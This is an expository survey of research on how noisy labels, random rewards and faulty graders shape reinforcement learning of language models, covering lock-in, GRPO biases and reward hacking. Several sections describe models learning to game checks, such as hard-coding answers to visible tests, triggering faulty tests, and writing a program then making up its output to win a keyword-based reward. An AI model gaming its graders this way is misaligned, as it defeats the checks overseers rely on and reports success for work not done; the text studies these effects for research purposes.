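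Zhu and Kang studied the most active kind of wrong label, the model's own mistakes. Shao and colleagues had earlier used wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the answer key and found that training on them came within 5% of training on correct labels. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these labels and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the grader had not recognised a correct answer written in a different form. Using two language models, a symbolic checker and checks by hand, they removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

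They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems for three passes. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct labels, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. When they mixed wrong labels with correct ones, the drop in score grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with all labels wrong.

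The average reward was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with correct ones, so training looked more successful. The model was already prone to the mistakes being rewarded, which made them easy to repeat. Its outputs also became less varied and its solutions shorter. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which easy rewards for familiar errors leave little incentive to look for the right answer. The trained model still beat the untrained one when each had a single try at a problem, but with several tries it scored up to 6.1 points lower. The single-try improvement could occur even if J were zero or less on every question, because learning the answer format also raises the score.

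When Zhu and Kang used random integers as the answer key, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training. This does not fit the formula, which implies that labels the model can rarely match are harmless. One possible reason is that the few rewarded attempts were lucky guesses, which large updates then reinforced.

Real annotation errors also lowered scores. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions to be turned into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. They trained five larger models on the original and corrected versions, going through the examples ten times, so each remaining error appeared ten times. The models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected one.

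Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models tolerated more wrong labels of a similar kind. They replaced the correct label with the model's most frequent wrong answer for a chosen share of the questions. With up to 30% wrong labels, most combinations of model and subject performed nearly as well as with correct labels, and Qwen models did so with up to 70% in mathematics and science. Results worsened from 50% for Qwen on graph puzzles and for Llama on mathematics. Unlike Zhu and Kang, Rahman and colleagues kept only questions that the model could already answer correctly in at least one of 16 tries, which guaranteed some right attempts to reinforce wherever the label was correct.

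They also suggest why models differ in ways that J does not explain. Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost equally well however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising answers. With eight correctly labelled training problems, Llama-3.2-3B came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Rahman and colleagues found that the models which memorised quickly often gave reasoning that did not support their answers. A model that can learn answers without the reasoning can learn wrong answers just as easily. This weakness seems to come from earlier training rather than the model family, since a Llama model given further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning generalised in conditions where it had previously failed.

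## How one-off luck can still mislead real training runs

The proof shows only that one-off luck cancels on average. In a training run, each update changes what the agent tries next, so early luck can keep the agent from gathering the evidence that would correct for it. Popular training algorithms also alter the update in ways the proof does not cover, and some methods learn only from the attempts that turned out best.

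### Lock-in

Suppose the coding agent is equally likely to choose careful repair (method A), which fixes the bug 60% of the time, or a hasty patch (method B), which fixes it 30% of the time. Training uses a step size of 10, a hundred times the 0.1 in the earlier example. It uses no baseline, so failures don't change the policy and the odds stay even until the first success. In one run out of three, that success comes from B. The score for B is −0.5, so θ falls by 5 and the chance of choosing A drops from 50% to 0.7%.

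The agent now uses B almost every time. Let p be the small chance of choosing A. Each further success with B lowers θ by 10p, and B succeeds on 30% of attempts, so θ falls by about 3p per attempt. When p is small, this reduces p by about 3p² per attempt, which gives p ≈ 1 ÷ (148 + 3t) after t more attempts. The chance that any one attempt is a success with A is 0.6p. Adding up these shrinking chances gives

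probability of no success with A after t attempts ≈ (1 + 3t ÷ 148)^−0.2.

This is 80% after 100 attempts, 54% after 1,000 and still about 35% after 10,000. By then a run that has had no success with A tries it only about once in 30,000 attempts.

The update remains unbiased. When p is 0.7%, a success with A occurs about once in 250 attempts and raises θ by nearly 10. A success with B occurs in three of every ten attempts and lowers θ by only 0.07. The average update is about +0.02, towards A, consistent with the proof. Over many parallel runs, a few large jumps towards A outweigh the many small steps towards B, but a single run may go a very long time without such a jump.

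A baseline removes the steady drift. With a baseline of 0.45, the first lucky patch lowers θ by only 2.75, which leaves A's share at 6%. If the baseline then follows the agent's average reward, B's failures push the policy towards A about as much as its successes push it away. But failures with A now lower its share too. If the next attempt with A fails, which happens 40% of the time, A's share drops from 6% to 0.3%, and the agent then succeeds with A only about once in 500 attempts.

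Smaller steps give more protection. With a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, the first lucky patch leaves A at 48.8%. A would fall to 0.7% only after about 1,500 successes with B and none with A.

In the toy case the agent eventually returns to A, because B's successes push less and less as p shrinks. In some algorithms the push doesn't weaken this way. The natural policy gradient rescales each update so that a step changes the policy by a similar amount at any point in training. For a choice between two actions, it divides the ordinary update by p(1 − p). Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested it on two options with fixed rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, which is equivalent to rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline. They ran it 100 times at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs ended on the worse option, from the smallest step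 size to the largest. Because the rewards were fixed, the only chance element was which option the agent drew.

Under this rule, once the agent strongly prefers the worse option, each choice of that option lowers θ by about the same amount. The chance of trying the better option then shrinks exponentially, fast enough that the agent may never try it again. Chung and colleagues prove a formula for this risk. With the same rewards and baseline and a step size of 0.1, once the chance of choosing the better option is 0.7%, the agent has at least a 93% chance of never choosing it.

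Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, trace the difference to what they call the committal rate, which is how fast an algorithm would settle on an option if it happened to draw that option every time. They prove that the ordinary policy gradient, for a policy with one adjustable number per action, reaches the best option with a probability that approaches 1. The natural gradient has some chance of settling permanently on any option, however bad, even though its updates are also unbiased. With exact gradients, however, the natural gradient does better because it is much faster. They also show that this trade-off is general, since an algorithm that learns only from its own samples cannot close the gap to the best policy faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates, without some risk of permanent failure.

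Their proofs assume rewards without noise and do not establish which results still hold when rewards are noisy. The toy case has noisy rewards, and it shows that a long-run guarantee may be of little use in a run of 10,000 attempts.

Because of lock-in, baselines do more than reduce variance. Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that give the same variance, one above the variance-minimising value and one equally far below it. The agent had three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0. With the lower baseline, some runs settled on the option worth 0.7, while with the higher one all 15 runs reached the best option. If the baseline is below the second-best reward, choosing the second-best option makes it more likely to be chosen again, so the agent can settle on it. A baseline above that reward has the opposite effect. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reaches a similar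 conclusion for the natural gradient. Using the policy's average reward as the baseline guarantees that the method finds the best policy, because the updates become less aggressive, although their variance remains unbounded.

### The hot stove effect

Bad luck can do more lasting damage than good luck, because an agent that gives up on an option stops learning about it. Jerker Denrell and James March call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). The name comes from a cat Mark Twain described, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

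Suppose an agent has a familiar method that fixes 45% of bugs. It tries a new method three times and keeps it only if at least two of the attempts work. If the new method really fixes 60% of bugs, the agent drops it 35% of the time. If it fixes only 30%, the agent adopts it 22% of the time. An agent that wrongly adopts the new method will discover the 30% success rate through continued use and go back to the familiar method, but an agent that wrongly drops it gathers no further evidence about it and so doesn't correct the mistake.

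The agent's beliefs end up biased even though every result in this example is accurate. If it learns the better method's true success rate whenever it keeps that method, and otherwise estimates it from the three trials, its average estimate is 48% instead of 60%. Denrell and March found that the bias works against risky options, because their results vary more and so are more often bad at first. It also works against new options, because the agent drops them before getting the practice that would improve its results.

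A lucky success is therefore often safer than an unlucky failure, because it leads to more attempts of the same kind, which show that the success was luck. The lucky patch in the toy case did its harm indirectly, by using up attempts that would otherwise have tested careful repair. A policy that samples its actions never drops an option completely, but the unlucky failure that cut A's share from 6% to 0.3% came close to doing so.

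*Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) proposes an update that weakens this effect by giving less weight to failures of rarely chosen actions. For an action with a 1% chance of being chosen, a success with an advantage of +0.6 keeps 94% of its usual weight, while a failure with an advantage of −0.4 keeps only 14%. This helps an agent hold on to a rare discovery, and it sped up learning in the paper's image-classification test, where each answer was either right or wrong. If rewards are noisy, however, the same formula favours rare actions that are no better than average. A rare action that succeeds 40% of the time, against a baseline of 0.4, should on average become neither more nor less likely. With these weights, its lucky successes count far more than its failures, so the average update makes it more likely.

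### Clipping and division by the standard deviation

GRPO and the older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) have unintended biases. Both often make several updates from one batch of attempts, and clipping limits how far these updates can move the policy. The algorithm compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model produced it. With the common limit of 20%, a token from a better-than-average attempt stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by a fifth, and a token from a worse-than-average attempt stops contributing once its probability has fallen by a fifth.

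A 20% limit on the relative change in a token's probability affects common and rare tokens differently. A token at 2% stops gaining at 2.4% and stops losing at 1.6%. A token at 90% stops losing at 72%, but it can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108%. If rewards are random, the limit can therefore stop bad luck from further lowering a likely token's probability, but it never stops good luck from raising it. As a result, the model can drift towards whatever it already tends to do.

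Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that a lone success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of about 3.87, while each of eight successes among 16 gets 1. Without the division, the figures would be 0.94 and 0.5. Clipping does not remove this amplification because it limits changes in probability, not the size of the advantage.

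A lone success on a hard question may be a discovery or a lucky guess, and both receive the same boost. This boost can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose half the questions are of medium difficulty, and reasoning solves 55% of them while guessing solves 45%. The other half are hard, and reasoning never solves them while guessing solves 6%. Over all questions, reasoning succeeds 27.5% of the time and guessing 25.5%, so following the true gradient would make reasoning more likely.

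GRPO divides the difference between the two methods on each kind of question by the standard deviation of the rewards. With large groups and equal use of the two methods, the standard deviation is 0.5 on the medium questions and about 0.17 on the hard ones. Reasoning's lead of 0.10 on the medium questions then counts as 0.20, while guessing's lead of 0.06 on the hard ones counts as 0.35. The model therefore learns to guess, and more attempts would not help, because the bias is in the expected update. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division.

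### The dispute over random rewards

When coin flips decide the rewards, the true gradient is zero, so any consistent change in the model must have another cause. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with coin-flip rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

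*Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement to clipping, which would strengthen useful habits the model already has, such as writing code as part of a solution. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90% under these uninformative rewards, and that code use correlated with accuracy during training.

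Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested how different algorithms respond to random rewards by training the same model with each. With RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group, and REBEL, which approximates the natural gradient, performance stayed flat under random rewards and improved under correct ones. Under random rewards, PPO and GRPO raised or lowered performance considerably, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed and harmed it with another. In a separate test with two equally good options and no language model, GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE showed no such tendency. These results support the proof for unbiased algorithms and suggest that the shortcuts in PPO and GRPO caused these changes.

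Chen and colleagues dispute that clipping is the cause. When they repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could fall with it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The runs without clipping are better evidence than this ratio. Under random rewards, the unclipped part of the update averages zero, so its total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total from a consistent bias grows in proportion to that number. If all of the clipping correction pointed the same way, its total would match that of the unclipped part after about 300 independent updates. Dividing by the standard deviation cannot create such a bias, because GRPO's advantages still average zero under random rewards, as Chen and colleagues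 proved.

Their own explanation is model strength. A model that usually answers correctly produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so random rewards should do it less damage. In their tests, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model was trained without clipping and rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its training became unstable. On harder problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without improving, while stronger models gained.

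However, their formula defines damage as the difference between what a model would have learned from correct rewards and what it learns from random ones. A model learns nothing on average from random rewards, so the expected damage is everything it would have learned from correct ones. This is small for a strong model, which has little left to learn, and equally small for a model that is almost always wrong. The formula may explain why strong models have steadier learning curves, but not why the curves rise.

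A third explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems before this training. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of the problems exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The same work, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a clean set of problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The Llama result in Chen and colleagues is weak evidence against contamination, because they report that both the base model and the model that taught it show contamination on MATH-500. Contamination alone is not enough to explain the gains, however, because their smaller Qwen model may also be contaminated and did not gain as much.

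Part of the 21.4 points may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the gains from several studies, including this one, with what the untrained models can do under better prompts. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 19.4% over its default prompt, without any training. Because its score can rise this much without training, the model is poorly suited to measuring what is learned from rewards.

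In the newest work, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems and used a different model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Its developers had published snapshots from throughout its training, and the study trained successive ones further. With the snapshot from the end of general pre-training, random rewards added 4.3 points on average and correct rewards added 79.5. With a snapshot that had a little more training on selected, higher-quality data, random rewards added 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%. Leaked test answers cannot explain all of these gains, because the problems were new.

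The gain was also erratic. It came from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve snapshots from this later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three snapshots showed a gain of more than 10 points.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues gave the earlier and later versions identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The number of wrong answers rewarded by accident was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference. They also replaced the questions with random tokens, which left no right answers to reinforce. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems, but without the instruction no run exceeded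 23%. Training probably improved a general way of responding to maths prompts, and Mao and colleagues accept that this improvement may be as superficial as producing answers more reliably.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, find that the effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. Random rewards on a narrow set of maths prompts can improve a model that already tends to answer them correctly, but on a broad mixture they make its outputs more random and its abilities worse. They suggest that likely answers are sampled more often and so receive more accidental rewards. This cannot be the whole mechanism, because likely answers also receive more accidental penalties, and the score corrects for how often the policy chooses each action.

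Random drift may account for some of the results that the other explanations don't cover. Even if drift changes a model's parameters by zero on average, it can still change the model's average accuracy. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain far more, so large gains in the few runs where the model happens to pick up a useful habit can outweigh small losses in many others. This would fit both the gains without clipping and the four successful runs out of eight, although neither study tests it directly.

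Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, call the question open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The later experiments by Mao and colleagues make contamination or answer accuracy less plausible as a complete explanation, but they do not establish a mechanism. A higher test score after training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the rewards, unless a run with random rewards does not produce the same gain.

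### Selecting on outcomes

Policy gradients learn from failures as well as successes, so a strategy's unlucky attempts offset its lucky ones. Some other training methods lack this balance. One trains a model to imitate the highest-return attempts in a log of past behaviour and discards the rest. Another trains it on all attempts, each labelled with its return, and then asks it for a high return. Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* that this fails when returns depend partly on chance.

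Suppose a log holds 1,000 attempts at a safe action that always gives a reward of 5, and 1,000 at a gamble that gives 10 one time in five and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2. The best tenth of the log is the 200 winning gambles. A model trained to imitate them will always gamble and average 2 per attempt, when the safe action would have given it 5. A model trained on the whole log and then asked for a return of 10 would also gamble, because only gambles ever gave that much. A larger log would not help, because it would contain the same proportions.

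Training only on successes is less dangerous when the reward is simply pass or fail. Suppose the coding agent uses A and B equally often, and A passes twice as often as B. If the agent trains only on attempts that passed, two thirds of its examples come from A. It then uses A two thirds of the time, and a second round raises this to 80%. Every pass earns the same reward, so a lucky attempt with a risky method can't score higher than a pass with a reliable one. The danger returns when the cutoff for success is higher than any score the reliable method can reach.

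Choosing the best of several noisy estimates causes a related error. If ten options are equally good and each measurement has normally distributed noise, the highest measurement is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. Suppose a developer has ten versions of the coding agent that each fix 45% of bugs, and tests each on a different set of 100 bugs. The scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the winner will typically score about 53%. On new bugs, it will fix about 45%.

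The same caution applies to the best runs in the random-reward experiments. The best of 32 equally good runs would score about two standard deviations above average by chance. A rise from 20.5% to 68.5% is too large to be explained by chance in testing, but it describes the luckiest run rather than a typical one.

Hado van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, analyses how the Q-learning algorithm can overestimate the value of actions. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and assumes that the agent will take the action with the highest estimate in the next situation. If ten actions there are equally good, the algorithm uses the highest of the ten estimates, which is too high by luck, and passes the excess back to the action that led there. This can happen even when the average of the ten estimates is exactly right. When the agent tries the overrated action, the results bring its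 estimate down. An agent that learns from a fixed log cannot try the action, so the inflated value can spread to every earlier decision that leads to it.

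## Why repeatable quirks and broken checks are reinforced

One-off luck misleads training when there are too few samples to average it out, or when the algorithm is biased. A repeatable quirk or a broken check can mislead even an unbiased algorithm with unlimited samples, because it raises the average reward of a behaviour, and a policy gradient trains the policy to increase average reward.

### The part of the reward that a fault adds

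To separate faults from luck, write the reward of one attempt as

r = v(a) + b(a) + e,

where v(a) is the average true reward of action a, b(a) is the average amount that faults add to or take from it, and e is one-off luck, which averages zero for every action. The luck drops out of the expected update as before, which leaves

average of (score × v(a)) + average of (score × b(a)).

The term with v(a) is the gradient of the true reward. The term with b(a) is zero if b(a) is the same for every action, but a fault that rewards one action more than another adds a second gradient.

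Random grading errors also contribute to b(a), but they only narrow the differences between actions as long as the grader is better than chance. A systematic error can give a high b(a) to an action that never completes the task. For example, Method C, which triggers the faulty test, has v = 0 and b = 1.

Suppose the coding agent is equally likely to use careful repair (method A) or method C. The true reward pushes the policy towards A with a strength of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, and the fault pushes it towards C with a strength of 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, so the expected update is 0.10 towards C. With the average reward as the baseline, this update is two standard errors from zero after about 12 attempts, compared with 40 when the choice is between A and the hasty patches of method B. With 4,000 attempts, the expected update is still 0.10 towards C and the standard error falls to 0.003. More samples therefore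 only give a more precise estimate of the update for the wrong objective.

In practice, drawing more samples can even make a model learn an exploit sooner. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. In one set of problems, a model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to tests it could see. When the model made more attempts at each problem, the share of attempts that exploited the loophole could reach half at an earlier training step. Deng and colleagues suggest that more attempts give a rare exploit more chances to turn up. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably adds to this, since it gives a lone success about twice as large an advantage in a group of 64 as in a group of 16.

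### When a fault pays better than honest work

If the faulty test fires every time, C earns 1 and beats A by 0.4. If it fires half the time, C earns 0.5 and loses to A by 0.1. But for a weaker agent whose honest repairs succeed only 20% of the time, C beats honest repair by 0.3 even when the test fires half the time. The same fault can therefore come to dominate a weaker agent's behavior while leaving a stronger agent's unchanged.

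The comparison can also change during training, because an agent whose repairs succeed 20% of the time at first may later reach 60%. If its repairs start succeeding more than 50% of the time while C is still rare, C becomes even rarer. But if C becomes the agent's main method first, the agent gets little practice at repair and may never reach 50%.

These figures apply when the agent cannot tell which tasks have the faulty test. If half of the tasks have it and the agent learns to recognise those tasks, it can use C on them and A on the rest. It then earns 0.8 on average, more than with either method alone.

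### How fast an exploit spreads

Suppose C starts at 1% of attempts and its average reward is 0.4 higher than A's. How long C takes to reach 50% depends on the algorithm. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) explains that each natural policy gradient update multiplies an action's probability by e^(step size × average reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The odds of C against A therefore grow by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, per unit of training time, defined as the step size times the number of updates. The odds start at 1 to 99, so reaching even odds takes ln 99 ÷ 0.4 = 11.5 units, or 115 updates with a step size of 0.1. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that, with very small steps, this rule is the replicator equation, which describes competing types in evolutionary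 game theory.

The ordinary gradient is slower because the agent learns about C only when it uses C. The push on θ is the gap multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is C's share of attempts, so at 1% it is about a hundredth of the natural gradient's push. Adding up the time from a share of p to one half gives

time = [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)] ÷ gap,

which is about 270 units for a start at 1%.

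| C's share at the start | Units to reach 50%, natural gradient | Units to reach 50%, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 | 33 |
| 1% | 11.5 | 270 |
| 0.1% | 17.3 | 2,530 |
| 0.01% | 23.0 | 25,000 |

Making the exploit ten times rarer adds about six units of time under the natural gradient but multiplies the time by about ten under the ordinary gradient. Language model training follows neither rule exactly, and experiments have found both patterns.

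The additive pattern appears in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report by the company Prime Intellect on its own experiments. The report also advertises free credits for the company's training service. Prime Intellect trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps to write stories about an ancient forest, and added an undisclosed bonus to the reward for any story that contained a chosen word.

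| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect reports that above 1%, each doubling of the initial frequency saves three to five steps. It also claims that frequency matters less below 1%, but "Tuesday" was half as common as "copper" and took more than twice as long. The three rarest words are hard to compare because every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of stories out of 640, so these words may have appeared in only three, two and one of them.

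The multiplicative pattern appears in a larger experiment. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with language models as judges. The judges sometimes accepted certain kinds of empty or irrelevant answers. The model almost never gave these answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples that included them at known rates. For each kind of answer, they calculated the exposure by multiplying how often the model gives it by how often the judge accepts it.

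An exploit took hold in 12 of the main runs. The first answer to take hold was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only 6. Halving the exposure roughly doubled the time before an exploit took hold, as the ordinary gradient would imply.

Exposure predicts which exploit spreads first but not always which one lasts. Once an exploit fills most of each group, the group's mean reward rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, and only an answer the judge accepts more often can still become more common. In several runs, a more reliably accepted answer replaced the first exploit to spread. Deng and colleagues saw something similar in the problems with visible tests, where flawed programs that happened to pass were common at first and hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded answers came to dominate.

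Deng and colleagues also found that a model with a higher initial rate of exploitation sometimes took longer to reach 50%. This is compatible with the results of Lyu and colleagues, who compared exploits under a single set of training settings. Deng and colleagues varied model size, learning rate, problem order and the number of attempts, all of which can affect how quickly a model reaches 50%.

### Faults that training never finds

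A fault affects training only if the agent triggers it. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each attempt, the chance that it occurs at least once in 76,800 attempts is about 7%. Exploits that need several unusual steps are much less likely. If a quirk is rewarded only after ten unusual choices in a row, each with a 10% chance, one attempt in ten billion will find it, and the agent gets no reward for making only some of those choices.

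Lyu and colleagues ran 76,800 attempts with an unprimed model against an easily fooled judge. The model gave only five answers of the exploitable kinds, and none of them spread. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The policy began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

Prime Intellect concludes that "there is no rarity floor for hacks". This holds for the expected update, which reinforces any highly rewarded behaviour with a probability above zero. But the rarest word in its experiments would have appeared about 20 times during training even if it had not become more common, so the experiments provide little evidence about exploits that a run may never produce.

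Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that rare faults can be harmless for a while, even if training uses the exact gradient, which takes account of every possible output. The proof applies to a simple softmax policy and a single prompt. It gives a safe limit on the initial probability of the wrongly rewarded outputs. This limit shrinks exponentially with training time, so a fault that is too rare to matter in a short run may still matter in a long one. If the errors in the reward are no larger than 1 and we allow the fault to change the policy's probabilities by at most one percentage point, the limit in the simplest case is about one in a million after one unit of training time and one in 24 billion after two. The limit is very cautious, since in the table for method C an exploit that starts at one in ten thousand takes 25,000 units to reach 50%.

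### Planted errors in an arithmetic grader

Egashira and colleagues made the most direct comparison of random and systematic errors. They wanted to measure true performance while training on faulty rewards, so they chose a task that can be graded without error, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers (for example, 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756). They set the difficulty so that the models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with correct rewards.

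Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each run used a grader with a different fault and lasted 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four attempts at each question. No question came up twice, so the models could learn only general habits and could not memorise wrong answers to particular questions. They then tested the models on 500 new questions, with the following first-try results.

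| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepted half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejected half of all right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejected right answers that used a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
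| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Egashira and colleagues use "delay" for slower learning that ends near the normal level, "plateau" for learning that stops early, and "collapse" for true performance that falls. OLMo reached 80.0% under random rejections, well short of 93.5%, so "delay" fits that run only if longer training would have closed the gap.

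The plateau under the 10% tolerance occurred because nearly all attempts received the same reward. By about step 50, the model had learned to get close to the right answer, and the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer it gave. The advantages were therefore nearly all zero, so further training did little to make the answers exact.

The two keywords had such different effects because each came with its own style of answer. With "Certainly", the model opened with the word and then usually worked through the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program and then made up the program's output, giving −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. In both cases, once nearly every attempt contained the keyword, the rewards no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy stayed close to what that style of answer produced.

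The plateaued scores may overstate what those models learned. The untrained Qwen model already got 53.3% right on the first try when sampled at a lower temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often. Part of its rise to 64.3% with "Certainly" may therefore reflect more consistent output rather than better arithmetic.

Systematic false negatives did much less damage, even in an extreme case. Egashira and colleagues tried a grader that rejected every answer in English, and at first nearly all the answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the task. As long as a grader accepts some right answers and no wrong ones, only a right answer can earn the full reward, whereas a false positive lets a wrong answer earn it too.

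Some false positives were also hard to exploit. When the grader accepted any answer within a certain length range, usually fewer than 30% of the models' wrong answers fell within it, and the false positives only delayed learning. The effect was stronger for wide ranges and for lengths near 300 tokens, which was about the length the models settled on in normal training.

The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters, but it changed when training started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. This model never produced the word "python" during training, so that fault had no effect on it. But most of the tolerances that caused only a plateau in the other models made this one collapse, perhaps because it could already give nearly correct answers.

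### Which triggers do the damage

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. They score each attempt with the faultless grader, compute its advantage within its group, and average the advantages of the attempts that contain the trigger. This average is positive if attempts with the trigger are right more often than other attempts at the same questions, and negative if less often.

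They measured this for three-word phrases in 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo model. They then trained about 60 models, each with a grader that accepted any answer containing one particular phrase. Each phrase had appeared in 5% to 15% of the original answers, so even the rarest were fairly common. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
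|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau. They are part of a normal solution, so a model that uses them more often still does the calculation. Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. "Reason step by" came from the prompt's instructions, which the model learned to copy repeatedly without answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and it faded without doing harm.

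The calculation for method C does not explain why "let me verify" became less common. Answers with that phrase always earned 1 when the average answer earned far less, so the phrase should have spread. Egashira and colleagues say that such phrases die out because the true reward does not reinforce them, but these runs did not use the true grader. The calculation may fail because it treats using the phrase as a separate choice, whereas a language model uses a phrase only where the preceding text leads up to it. If training on ordinary right answers makes such preceding text rarer, the phrase can disappear before its own rewards have much effect.

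Conditional advantage also leaves out how reliably a fault occurs. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with graders that accepted the keyword only some of the time. At 80%, the models learned much more slowly but had not completely collapsed by the end. The Qwen run began to collapse, then recovered after about step 100. The comparison of average rewards implies this, because Qwen can learn to get about 86% of the sums right, which earns a higher average reward than a trick that works 80% of the time. At 50%, the models ignored the keyword and learned almost normally.

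The result at 50% is more surprising, because the models started with only about 20% of their answers correct and the trick initially earned more reward. Their accuracy probably passed 50% before the trick became common. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses only the faultless grader's rewards, so it does not change with how often the fault occurs.

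A grader with a lower error rate at the start of training can produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues took the grader that accepted answers slightly too high or too low and made it accept errors on one side only. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. Suppose the right answer is 100. If the grader accepts anything from 90 to 110, a model that makes small mistakes is most likely to be rewarded when it aims for 100. If the grader accepts only 100 to 110, the best target is 105, so the reward teaches the model to overestimate.

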